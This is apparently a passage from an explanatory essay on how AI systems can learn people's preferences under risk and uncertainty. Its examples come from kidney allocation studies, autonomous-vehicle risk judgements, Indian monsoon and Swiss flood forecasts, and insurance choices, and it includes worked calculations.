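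The researchers simulated five years of daily matching. Without priorities, about 62% of pairs found a match, whatever the patient's profile. With priorities, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Most of the change affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced ones between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, hardly changed the results.

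The size of the weights can matter when patients have different chances of receiving a transplant. Many planned transplants fall through, and the simulation assumes that half of them do. Suppose instead that the algorithm has to choose between a 30% chance of a transplant for the top patient and a 90% chance for the one with skin cancer in remission. With the original weights, the first option scores 0.30 and the second 0.21. With the evenly spaced weights, they score 0.30 and 0.90. The two sets of weights lead to opposite choices here, even though they break ties in almost the same way.

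### The forecast behind a patient's age

Someone who would allocate a kidney to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old may value youth itself or may expect the younger patient to live longer with the kidney. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about such choices, and eight of them used age as a stand-in for the years a patient would gain. A weight fitted to their answers would combine their values with their private forecasts. These forecasts are like the judge's expectations about how a robot's clip continues.

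Some studies state how many years of life each patient can expect to gain, but this figure is an average. Ten expected years could mean ten fairly certain years or an even chance of twenty or none. Two of the interviewees themselves pointed out that nobody can guarantee those years.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, tested how seeing a forecast affects people's judgments about patients. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into two groups. Each worker judged 29 pairs of patients. One group saw whether each patient had donated a kidney, how long they had been waiting, and how advanced their kidney disease was. The other group also saw each patient's chance of being alive five years after the transplant, which ranged from 72% to 98%.

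The researchers expected the extra figure to change nothing when it was the same for both patients, but even then it changed how much weight people gave the other facts. This may be rational. A worker might favour the patient with less advanced disease only because she expects him to live longer, and she loses that reason if she learns that both patients have an 85% chance. When the patient people already tended to prefer also had the better chance, the preference became stronger.

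A second experiment compared predictions attributed to an AI system with those attributed to a doctor. The AI's predictions influenced choices more, and they also caused a larger drop in the weight people gave to the other facts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may treat an AI prediction as a summary of everything else on the screen. On the study's measure of influence, the difference between the two sources was 0.122 for workers under 40 and 0.027 for older workers, though the researchers do not claim that age caused this. In the doctoral dissertation *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) also reports that AI predictions affect ethical preferences more strongly than human predictions do.

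The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and they may have had different ideas about how soon another kidney would become available. Still, *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022) reports a similar effect when people chose which of two households should receive scarce help. Earlier exposure to numerical predictions of outcomes moved them from favouring the more vulnerable household to favouring the better outcome about a third of the time. So if a developer learns weights from people who haven't seen predictions, then uses those weights in a system that shows predictions, the same people may no longer endorse them.

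### Why a survival chance is not one more fact about a patient

An obvious way to include the forecast is to add the survival chance $p$ to the list of patient features. If $x$ contains the other facts, the score becomes

$$s = \beta^\top x + \gamma p.$$

This fits choices between patients, but it is not a model of preferences over forecasts. Under expected utility, a patient who receives the kidney either survives or dies, so the value of the transplant is

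$$p\,u(x,\text{survives}) + (1-p)\,u(x,\text{dies}).$$

Here the chance of survival is multiplied by the value of survival for the particular patient. In the additive score, a percentage point of survival is worth the same for everyone, and the other facts count just as much when a transplant has no chance of working. Suppose one patient has two children, another has none, and a transplant would certainly fail in both. The additive score still ranks the parent higher by the full weight of two children, although the children would gain nothing.

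Adding products such as "chance times number of children" would fix this, but the developer would need comparisons across a wide range of chances to estimate their weights. Between 72% and 98%, an additive score and a multiplied one can be very similar.

The score also leaves out what happens to the patient who does not receive the kidney. Suppose there is one kidney for two patients, Elif and Farid, and their chances of being alive in five years are as follows:

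| | With the kidney | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Elif | 98% | 90% |
| Farid | 80% | 40% |

If the score includes only the chance of survival after a transplant, Elif leads Farid by 98% to 80%. But the kidney would raise her chance by 8 percentage points and his by 40. The expected number of survivors is 1.38 if Elif gets the kidney and 1.70 if Farid does.

Even this calculation does not settle the choice for everyone. If the two patients' fates are independent, the probability that both die is 1.2% if Elif gets the kidney and 2% if Farid does. Someone who wants above all to avoid losing both would choose Elif. If two survivors have a utility of 1 and none has a utility of 0, that choice is right for anyone who assigns one survivor a utility above about 0.98. Few people would probably value one survivor that highly, but comparisons of patient profiles cannot show whether anyone does.

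In *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, Sullivan (2020) asked about survival more directly and with real consequences. Participants allocated a kidney transplant among real cats with kidney failure after learning each cat's expected survival. These survival figures determine how much survival one cat loses for each unit that another gains, so by varying them Sullivan could estimate how people trade total survival against equality. Weights for individual patients cannot show this tradeoff.

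### Answers that change from one day to the next

Learning any of these trade-offs is harder if people's answers change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. The analysis included 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second, because the rest answered too few questions.

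In the second study, people almost always gave the same answer each time to the three easy pairs. On the three pairs that divided the participants, 12 to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual answer. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18% across both studies.) Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the difficult pairs, they took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the rest. Answers also changed more often when the person's fitted scores for the two patients were close. This matches the pairwise comparison model's assumption, but the test is partly circular because the fitted scores come from the same person's answers.

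Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Disagreement within a person was therefore almost as large as disagreement between people, but roughly half of the within-person disagreement may come from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, the session models still agreed only 89% of the time.

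*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Predictions for the least stable participants had an error rate 5 to 16% higher than predictions for the stable ones, and that error rate grew over time. Some of these people had started to consider fewer facts. If the changes in people's answers are random slips, a developer should average all the answers, but if people have changed their minds after reflection, the later answers should count more.

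Interviews by Keswani and colleagues help explain why simple models fit such choices imperfectly. Half of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four people changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of those six said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

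A developer can add thresholds to a model fairly easily, but fairness is harder to add. Some interviewees thought that obesity affected the result of a transplant but hesitated to count it against patients who could not help being obese, and a few would use contested facts only to break ties. In the data, a person who is reluctant to use a fact can look like someone who thinks it has little effect on the outcome.

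### Cars that may or may not hit someone

In the best-known moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the outcome of each choice is certain. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, used an online game to collect about 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare when it has to kill one group of people or another. But a real car can only estimate whether it will hit anyone, and it may have to choose between a likely collision with one person and an unlikely collision with another.

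In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 participants across two experiments about a car that could either brake in its lane or swerve, with a risk of hitting another road user either way. They told participants that the chance of a collision was 20%, 50% or 80%, or that it was unknown.

If each action endangers one person and the injuries would be equally serious, a car that minimises expected harm compares the two risks. It swerves if staying has a 50% chance of a collision and swerving has 20%, and stays if the figures are reversed. The participants also responded to the probabilities, but they treated staying in lane as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. When the probabilities were unknown, their judgements varied less. In the second experiment, learning that the car had hit someone affected participants'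 judgement of staying less than their judgement of swerving.

A learner that doesn't account for this default will wrongly infer that people value some lives more than others. Suppose Greta wants the car to stay in its lane when staying carries a 50% risk and swerving a 20% risk, but to swerve when the risk of staying rises to 80%. A learner that assumes she minimises expected harm will infer that she considers hitting the person beside the road between 2.5 and 4 times as bad as hitting the person in the lane. But she may value both equally and want the car to stay unless swerving lowers the risk by some minimum between 30 and 60 percentage points.

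The two explanations imply different choices when the risks are small. If the risk is 5% for staying and 1% for swerving, the car should swerve under the first explanation, because the risk of staying is five times as high. Under the second, it should stay, because swerving lowers the risk by only four percentage points. A developer could therefore tell the two explanations apart by asking about small risks, provided people understand the numbers.

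Later experiments also found that people consider probabilities but don't always follow expected value. In *Beyond Killing One to Save Five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied both the number of lives at stake and the chance of each outcome. When an action would probably harm people, judgements closely followed the expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost. When it was uncertain whether the action would save anyone, judgements departed from expected value. A planner that used one rule for both kinds of uncertainty would not match these judgements.

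Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied ordinary traffic rather than emergencies. A car in ordinary traffic shifts small risks between people whenever it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. In a representative survey in Germany, people used an interactive picture to show how the car should drive. Their choices differed significantly from those that would simply avoid collisions, and they accepted some risk to themselves to protect other road users. These were stated choices on a screen, so they may overstate the risk people would accept as passengers.

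### When nobody knows the probability

The cases with unknown probabilities raise a separate problem, which economists call ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize.

No single probability can explain both bets. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that the chance of red in the second is below one half. Preferring it when black wins implies the same for black, but the two chances have to add up to one. These people violate Savage's axioms, so the learner cannot use his theorem to recover their beliefs.

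In one common model of ambiguity aversion, a person judges each action by the least favourable probability they consider possible. Suppose a car has a 40% risk of a collision if it stays on course, and somewhere between 10% and 60% if it swerves. Swerving is safer if we use the middle of that range, 35%, but someone who dislikes ambiguity may use the 60% and want the car to stay on course.

This gives two possible reasons for staying in lane when the risk of swerving is unknown. A developer can separate them by making the risks of staying and swerving equally uncertain. Dislike of ambiguity then gives no reason to favour either action, so anyone who still prefers to stay has some other reason, such as wanting a default. If the range reflects the forecaster's real ignorance and better sensors could narrow it, the car might also slow down and collect more information before it has to choose.

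### Sharing out a risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) proposes a planner that accounts for who bears each risk. It estimates the probability and severity of a collision for every road user on each possible path, then combines five principles: low total risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility for creating the danger, and an upper limit on acceptable risk. The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

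Suppose one path exposes three people to risks of 1, 1 and 4 in a million, and another exposes them to risks of 2, 2.5 and 2.5 in a million, with the same possible injury in each case. The first path has the lower total risk, 6 in a million compared with 7. The second spreads the risk more equally and lowers the highest individual risk from 4 to 2.5 in a million. Which path is better depends on how much weight is given to total risk, the highest individual risk and equality, and somebody has to choose those weights or learn them from people's judgements.

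Dilemmas in which deaths are certain cannot reveal such judgements. In this example, each path will most likely harm nobody, and a collision on either path would probably injure one person. The second path is fairer because of how it distributes the risk among people beforehand, which a list of who might be injured does not show.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a preference for fair chances to challenge expected utility as a guide to choices that affect several people. Suppose a doctor has one kidney for two patients, A and B, who need it equally and would benefit equally. She is indifferent between giving it to A and to B, but she would rather toss a fair coin than pick one herself, because the toss gives both a chance.

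If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the utilities of the two results, the expected utility of the toss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(B).$$

Since $u(A) = u(B)$, the coin toss has the same expected utility as giving the kidney to A directly. No choice of utilities can make the toss strictly better, and the independence axiom rules out her preference for it. Probability weighting cannot explain her preference either, because the weights in rank-dependent utility also add up to one. However she distorts the 50%, the weighted average of two equal utilities stays the same.

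Unlike a person who overestimates small risks, the doctor understands the probabilities and has a reason for her choice that most people would recognise. A system trained on her comparisons of patients would learn that A and B are tied, and might then always give the kidney to whichever comes first in the database.

Defenders of expected utility, such as the philosopher John Broome, reply that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "A gets the kidney because the doctor picked him", since in the second case B never had a chance. If the doctor gives the first outcome a higher utility, her preference for tossing the coin no longer conflicts with the axioms.

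The reply works, but it makes learning much harder. The developer can no longer take utilities from comparisons of patients and average them, because a patient winning a toss is a new outcome that those comparisons did not include. A 60% chance for A and a 70% chance for A each create another. If every lottery has its own outcomes with their own utilities, expected utility can fit any set of choices and predicts nothing about lotteries the doctor has not seen. The new utilities are also awkward to measure, because the usual method compares a certain outcome with a gamble, and "A for certain, after a fair toss that B might have won" is impossible.

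A workable compromise is to add a single measure of fairness to the description. Let $q$ be A's chance of receiving the kidney. A simple model values the lottery at

$$q\,u(A) + (1-q)\,u(B) - \lambda(2q-1)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the doctor dislikes unequal chances. The last term is zero for a fair toss and $\lambda$ if one patient receives the kidney without a draw. For two patients with equal claims, the fair toss is best whenever $\lambda$ is positive. If A has a slightly stronger claim, with utilities of 1 and 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best lottery gives A a 62.5% chance.

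Because the same $\lambda$ applies to every pair of patients, her answers to a few questions about lotteries can predict her answers to others, and wrong predictions can show that the model is too simple. It will be too simple if fairness also depends on earlier decisions. Someone who would toss a coin today might give the kidney to B if the last five went to patients like A. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues model how moral preferences respond to past allocations and to their expected effect on different social groups. The description of an outcome must then include this history, which again increases the amount of data needed.

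### What it means when someone chooses the coin

Most of the kidney surveys force people to pick a patient, so they cannot show whether someone would prefer to toss a coin. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied indecision instead of strict preferences, using patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers in such studies with those of language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When offered an option such as a coin toss, the models rarely took it, whereas people were more often undecided. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often and agree more with people's choices, but their uncertainty still did not match people's from case to case.

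Without the extra option, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6% for eight of the language models. This comparison has limited value because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model's figure comes from asking the same model 60 times. A single person with firm views would also give nearly the same answer every time. But if a hospital used one such model for all its decisions, patients of the less favoured type would be passed over almost every time, even where a large minority of the public would have chosen them.

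Choosing a coin toss is also ambiguous, because the person may be indifferent between the patients, unable to compare them, or convinced that both deserve a chance. An interviewer can test for indifference by slightly improving one patient's prospects, as with Dora's stocks and bonds. If the person still wants the toss, the interviewer can offer to let the hospital pick the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet. Someone who only wanted to avoid the decision has no reason to refuse this offer, but someone who cares about equal chances will insist on the coin.

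## Monsoon and flood forecasts: informing the user or building the preference into the warning

A weather service can send the same forecast to millions of people and let each of them decide what to do, whereas a doctor allocating one kidney between two patients has to decide for both. If the service turns the forecast into a warning, it has to decide for everyone how much risk is too much.

### Onset forecasts for 38 million farmers

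Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon, and their crops may fail if they sow after the first showers and a long dry spell follows. In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted weekly forecasts of the local start of the rains to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced them. For areas roughly 200 kilometres across, the system estimates the probability that the rains will start in each of the next four weeks, or later. A wet spell counts as the start only if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days.

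The system combines two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect without a forecast. In one area, past start dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June, because they have usually begun by then. A farmer who sees that they haven't begun should expect them soon, and the statistical model raises the chance to 42%.

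The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast because it reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that both AI models predicted the pause in their 20 May forecasts. The combined forecasts had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, about 20% better than forecasts based only on past start dates. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's skill, because past dates are a poor guide in an unusual year. Over the years 2000 to 2024, the improvement was 5 to 10%. In seven areas, the rains started before the first message went out.

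Much less is known about how the messages affected farmers. Aitken and colleagues do not report a measurement of the 2025 programme's effect. They rely instead on earlier randomised experiments, which found that farmers who receive forecasts change what they plant and how much they invest.

### One forecast for two thresholds

Suppose Hema and Ishan are deciding whether to change their planting plans in case the monsoon is late. Hema's family lives off the harvest, while Ishan has a well and a brother with a job in town. Each mistake has a cost, in arbitrary units:

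| | Changes plans, monsoon on time | Keeps plans, monsoon late |
|---|---|---|
| Hema | 3 | 7 |
| Ishan | 6 | 4 |

The calculation used for the quarantine official puts Hema's decision threshold at 30% and Ishan's at 60%. If the forecast gives a 45% chance of a late monsoon, Hema changes her plans and Ishan keeps his, and both are right by their own standards.

If the ministry sends only the most probable outcome, "on time", and Hema believes it, she keeps her plans. Her expected cost is then 0.45 × 7, or 3.15, whereas changing them would have an expected cost of 0.55 × 3, or 1.65. Sending "late" instead would mislead Ishan and raise his expected cost from 1.8 to 3.3, so neither message suits both of them.

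Aitken and colleagues prove the general version as the first proposition of their decision model. A forecast is well calibrated if events happen as often as it implies, so that a late monsoon follows 45% of the forecasts that give it a 45% chance. Let $\xi$ be such a forecast, $\omega$ the weather that follows, and $g(a,\omega)$ the farmer's payoff from action $a$. If she sees the probabilities, she can choose the action $a_\xi$ with the highest expected payoff. If she sees only a simplified message, she chooses some action $a_m$, which may be different. By the definition of $a_\xi$,

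$$\mathbb E_{\omega\sim\xi}\big[g(a_\xi,\omega)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\omega\sim\xi}\big[g(a_m,\omega)\big].$$

This holds for every forecast, so it also holds on average over the forecasts she will receive. Calibration is necessary because it makes the averages under $\xi$ match those she will experience. The result is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953, and it requires no assumption about her attitude to risk beyond expected utility, since $g$ can include that attitude.

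A farmer who understands how the ministry simplifies its forecasts can still make the wrong decision. Suppose half of the "on time" messages come from forecasts with a 5% chance of a late monsoon and half from forecasts with a 45% chance. Hema can work out that the chance averages 25%, so she keeps her plans every time. That is the right choice at 5% and the wrong one at 45%, but she can't tell from the message which forecast it came from.

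The guarantee holds only on average. If Hema changes her plans at 45% and the rains then arrive on time, a forecast of "on time" would have served her better that year.

Calibration also has to hold for each stated probability separately. Suppose a service says 40% half the time and 60% the other half, but a late monsoon follows 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Its average forecast is correct, yet Hema changes her plans at 40%, when the real chance of 20% is below her threshold. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. For forecasts to be reliable for such a rule with any cutoff, they have to be calibrated on each set of days with the same prediction. A service that doesn't know its users' thresholds needs this stronger condition. (The raw AI forecasts did not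 meet it, because they were overconfident, and the blending corrects for this.)

### What the farmer has to do

With this design, the ministry doesn't have to learn anybody's preferences, because each farmer applies their own when deciding. The ministry could not ask 38 million people about lotteries, and their thresholds depend on things it cannot see, such as wells, savings and relatives with jobs.

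But the farmer must then do several things that an adviser would otherwise do for her. She must understand what a 45% chance means and which event it refers to, and have some sense of her own threshold for acting, even if she can't name it. Aitken and colleagues say that people can interpret probabilities but that their understanding varies with the wording, so the team tested messages in focus groups.

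A farmer may also have to combine the forecast with what she already knows. Some farmers will, but others will take the number at face value. The second proposition therefore requires the forecast to include the information these farmers assume it includes. If the ministry had sent the 9% based on past start dates, a farmer who trusted it would have known less than a neighbour who had noticed that it wasn't raining.

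The model assumes that one farmer's decision does not affect another's payoff. This is reasonable if farmers sow a week later, but less so if millions of them switch to the same crop and its price falls.

The benefit of a forecast is hard to measure because a forecast can help a farmer while lowering her average income. In Aitken and colleagues' example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which has a probability of 10%. Insurance would leave her with 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Her utility is the square root of her income, so her expected utility is higher without insurance (9) than with it (8.5). When she receives a forecast that rules out a drought in 80% of years and puts the chance at 50% in the rest, she buys insurance only in the risky years. Her expected utility rises from 9 to 9.3, while her average income falls from 90 to 89.7. In terms of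 certainty equivalents, the forecast is worth about 5.5 units of income to her, but a trial that measured average income would show a small loss.

A single-season trial has a further problem because all the farmers in a region share the same weather. If the forecast puts the flood risk at 80% and no flood comes, the trial will measure only the cost of the precautions, however many farmers take part.

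Aitken and colleagues propose counting the farmers who change a decision after receiving a forecast. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected number who do so in one season is no higher than the number who benefit on average. Their assumptions include that farmers understand the forecast and respond to it in their own best interest. But a farmer who reads "45% chance of a late monsoon" as "the monsoon will be late" may also change her plans, and the test would count her as a success. The test measures whether the forecast changes farmers' decisions, and concluding that it helps them also requires testing whether they understand it.

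### Flood warnings and the penalty for underestimating

Flood warnings usually come as levels, such as "moderate" or "severe", so someone has to choose a level for each forecast. In *Improving Flood Prediction and Warning through Probabilistic Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Baste, Lerch and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to make this choice for Switzerland. A neural network produces a probabilistic forecast of runoff, the water that reaches the rivers, and the agent then chooses a warning level. During training, the agent earns a reward for the correct level and a penalty for underestimating the flood.

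Probabilistic forecasts are useful here. A network that predicted a single number underestimated the most extreme 0.1% of runoff values more than 90% of the time, while the upper range of the probabilistic forecasts included far more of them. The agent also did better than simple rules, such as basing the warning on the forecast's average or 99th percentile.

The size of the penalty determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose there are only two levels, a correct warning earns 1 point, an overestimate earns nothing and an underestimate costs $k$ points. If the probability of a severe flood is $p$, a severe warning earns $p$ on average and a moderate one earns $(1-p) - kp$. The severe warning is better when

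$$p > \frac{1}{2+k}.$$

With no penalty, the agent issues a severe warning when the probability is above 50%, and with a penalty of 8 it does so above 10%. Whoever chooses the penalty $k$ therefore sets the warning threshold for everyone in the valley. Baste and colleagues do not give the penalties in their conference abstract. If they scored the agent and the simple rules with the same rewards used in training, the agent's success shows that it learned the designers' trade-off well, but not that residents would agree with that trade-off.

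### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, is another way to build in a fixed attitude to risk. In *UAMDP*, Koren, Peretz and colleagues (2025) use it instead of the ordinary average to rank a planner's options.

Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for 1 million euros. Without them, there is a 90% chance of no damage, an 8% chance of 1 million euros of damage and a 2% chance of 10 million. The average damage is 280,000 euros, so a planner that minimises average cost leaves the barriers in storage. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the planner looks only at the worst tenth of cases. In millions of euros, their average is

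$$\frac{0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10}{0.10} = 2.8,$$

so it puts the barriers up. With $\alpha$ at 30%, the figure is about 0.93 million and the barriers stay in storage.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) equivalently describes the measure as an ordinary average over altered probabilities, in which no outcome's probability can rise by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the 2% chance of the worst flood counts as 20% and the 8% chance as 80%, which again gives 2.8. So the measure is a kind of probability weighting, with a formula chosen by an engineer rather than estimated by psychologists from people's choices. It also ignores everything outside the worst cases. Two plans with the same worst tenth get the same score even if one is far cheaper the rest of the time, and few people would be indifferent between them.

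Koren and colleagues tested their method on stock trading and shop inventories. In the trading test, the portfolio's largest fall from a peak was roughly half that of competing methods, and returns relative to risk were higher. Many investors would welcome both, but the tolerance for risk was set in advance, so an investor like Dora would get the same portfolio whether she was saving for a flat or for retirement.

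### Whose preferences does a warning express?

A fixed rule is sometimes unavoidable. Authorities cannot close a bridge only for cautious drivers, for example, and in a flash flood people may have no time to think about probabilities. But many responses to a warning are individual decisions, so the authorities could publish the probability alongside the warning level. The level would guide public measures, and people who want to make their own decisions could use the probability.

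When one threshold must apply to everyone, choosing it is a political decision, and programmers should not make it by picking a penalty or a value of $\alpha$. Officials could set the threshold openly, or researchers could infer it from past warnings or residents' answers. But averaging residents' thresholds would not settle how to weigh a few people in great danger against many who would be evacuated needlessly.

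Designers still have some influence over users when they publish probabilities. In the monsoon programme, they decided which event to forecast. They excluded rain that fell in April and May before the monsoon had reached southern India, because farmers in focus groups did not regard it as monsoon rain. They also had to choose weather models, and this choice can favour some users over others.

### A better forecast score and a worse decision

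*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) compares IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each system produces 50 possible versions of the coming weather. The comparison used forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, and three kinds of decision: when to protect crops from frost, when to protect people from heat, and how much electricity a wind farm should promise to deliver.

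For each decision, a cost function assigns a cost to every combination of action and weather. The simulated user takes the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, then incurs the cost of that action in the weather that occurs. Raeth and Ludwig represented many users by varying the temperature at which damage occurs and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake.

On standard measures of forecast quality, the two systems predicted temperature 15 days ahead about equally well. But using ArchesWeatherGen reduced costs by up to 15% for growers of hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and raised them by up to 11% for growers of sensitive crops. For heat protection ten days ahead, it reduced costs by up to 9% at high danger temperatures. The differences for wind power were small, though one day ahead ArchesWeatherGen led to slightly lower costs despite a slightly worse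 standard score for wind speed.

A standard forecast score rewards accuracy across the whole range of temperatures, but a decision depends mostly on accuracy near the temperature at which the best action changes. A grower whose plants die at −4 °C gains little from a better forecast of whether it will be 10 or 12 °C.

Raeth and Ludwig also measure decision calibration. A forecast has this property for a given decision if the cost that the user expects from her chosen action matches the cost she really incurs, on average. The difference is the cost gap:

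$$C_{\text{gap}} = \big|\,C_{\text{expected}} - C_{\text{observed}}\,\big|$$

When Hema sees a 45% chance of a late monsoon and changes her plans, she expects an average cost of 0.55 × 3, or 1.65. If a late monsoon follows only 30% of such forecasts, her actual average cost is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, which is 0.45 more than she expected.

A small gap does not guarantee good decisions. Forecasts many days ahead are more uncertain, and with these the wind farm's option with the lowest expected cost was often to switch off its turbines and promise nothing. That option has a small fixed cost, so the gap is zero however poor the forecast is. Raeth and Ludwig also calculate the gap for each observation before averaging, which penalises even a perfect forecast. If every 45% forecast is exactly right, Hema still pays either 3 or nothing in a given year, so her gap is 1.65 or 1.35. The observed costs are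 therefore easier to interpret than the gap.

The percentages are less certain than the general point because the cost functions are plausible examples that do not come from real growers or health authorities. Raeth and Ludwig also checked each system against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may explain some of the difference in costs. Still, a weather service that picks the system with the best overall score may unknowingly pick the worse one for some of its users.

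### Displaying a different number

Even a perfectly calibrated probability may not have the intended effect if people treat it as larger or smaller than it is. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to compensate by changing the number displayed. If people treat 90% as 80%, the system displays a true 80% as 90%. They calculated the displayed number by approximately reversing Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, with an exponent of 0.71 that an earlier survey had estimated for Americans. A short version of the work appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on AI agents.

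In the first experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played bank officers. They saw details of 20 loans and the predicted chance that each would be repaid, and could earn a small bonus for good decisions. Each participant saw the predictions in one of five forms: uncalibrated, calibrated, calibrated and then adjusted, adjusted without calibration, or adjusted but paired with random outcomes.

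Calibration alone made little difference to what people did. Their ratings followed the predictions most closely when the numbers were both calibrated and adjusted. This form did significantly better than every other form, except adjustment without calibration in the loan experiment, where the difference was not significant. People reported about the same trust in every form except the one with random outcomes, which they trusted less.

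The measure of success was the correlation between ratings and predictions, not the quality of decisions. Someone who always cancels above a 30% chance of rain and never below it is acting sensibly, but her ratings jump from one end of the scale to the other, so they correlate less well with the forecast than those of someone whose willingness to cancel rises steadily. The adjustment may therefore have made people's ratings more proportional to the forecast without improving their decisions.

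The adjustment is also imprecise at high probabilities. The approximate formula displays a true 80% as about 94%, which the original weighting formula turns into 85%. An exact reversal would display about 91%. And as with Clara's operation, an average estimate may be wrong for a particular person. If the true chance of a late monsoon is 32%, the system displays 28%. If Hema takes probabilities at face value, this falls below her 30% threshold, and she keeps her plans when she should have changed them.

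Showing people an altered number that leads to better decisions is probably easiest to justify when they decide on behalf of others. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%, and so turns down loans that his company would want him to approve. A system that has learned how he decides could show him 94%, which he would treat as 80%. Because his job is to pursue the company's goals, correcting his perception does not override a preference about his own life.

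But the number is still false, because a fifth of the loans marked 94% will default. A manager who tracks the loans will learn to discount the figures, and the system would then have to exaggerate more. Other readers, such as an auditor or the manager's successor, will be misled in a different way. The adjusted numbers are also no longer calibrated, so a user who reads them correctly does not get the guarantee behind the monsoon forecasts.

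The objection is stronger for people who decide about their own harvest or health, because part of what looks like misperception may be caution that they would defend. Secretly changing the number takes the decision away from them while appearing to leave it with them. A system could offer an adjusted display if users knowingly choose it and can see the true probability with one tap. It could also leave the number unchanged and make it easier to understand, for example by telling Hema that the monsoon came late in 9 out of 20 years with a forecast like this one.

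## Health insurance: language models that choose according to someone's attitude to risk

A farmer who sees a published probability can apply her own threshold to it. Someone comparing insurance plans may instead let a language model choose for her, and the model then has to apply her attitude to risk. Suppose Jana is choosing between two plans. The basic plan costs 1,000 euros a year and leaves her with a 10% chance of having to pay a 10,000-euro medical bill, while the full plan costs 2,500 euros a year and covers everything.

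In the most likely year Jana has no bill, so a model that plans for that year will recommend the basic plan to everyone. So will a model that compares average costs, which are 2,000 euros for the basic plan and 2,500 for the full one. But suppose Jana has the exponential utility function $u(c) = -e^{ac}$, where $c$ is her total cost and $a$, her risk aversion, is 0.0003 per euro. For her, the certainty equivalent of the basic plan is then a cost of

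$$\frac{1}{a}\ln\big(0.9\,e^{1000a} + 0.1\,e^{11000a}\big) \approx 4{,}560 \text{ euros},$$

so the full plan is much better for her.

### What "risk averse" leaves open

Jana might simply tell the model that she is risk-averse. That is true of anyone with a positive $a$, but such people can want different plans:

| Risk aversion $a$ | Certain cost as bad as the basic plan | Full plan is better if the chance of a bill exceeds |
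|---|---|---|
| 0 (average cost only) | 2,000 | 15% |
| 0.00005 | 2,260 | 12% |
| 0.0001 | 2,590 | 9% |
| 0.0003 | 4,560 | 3% |

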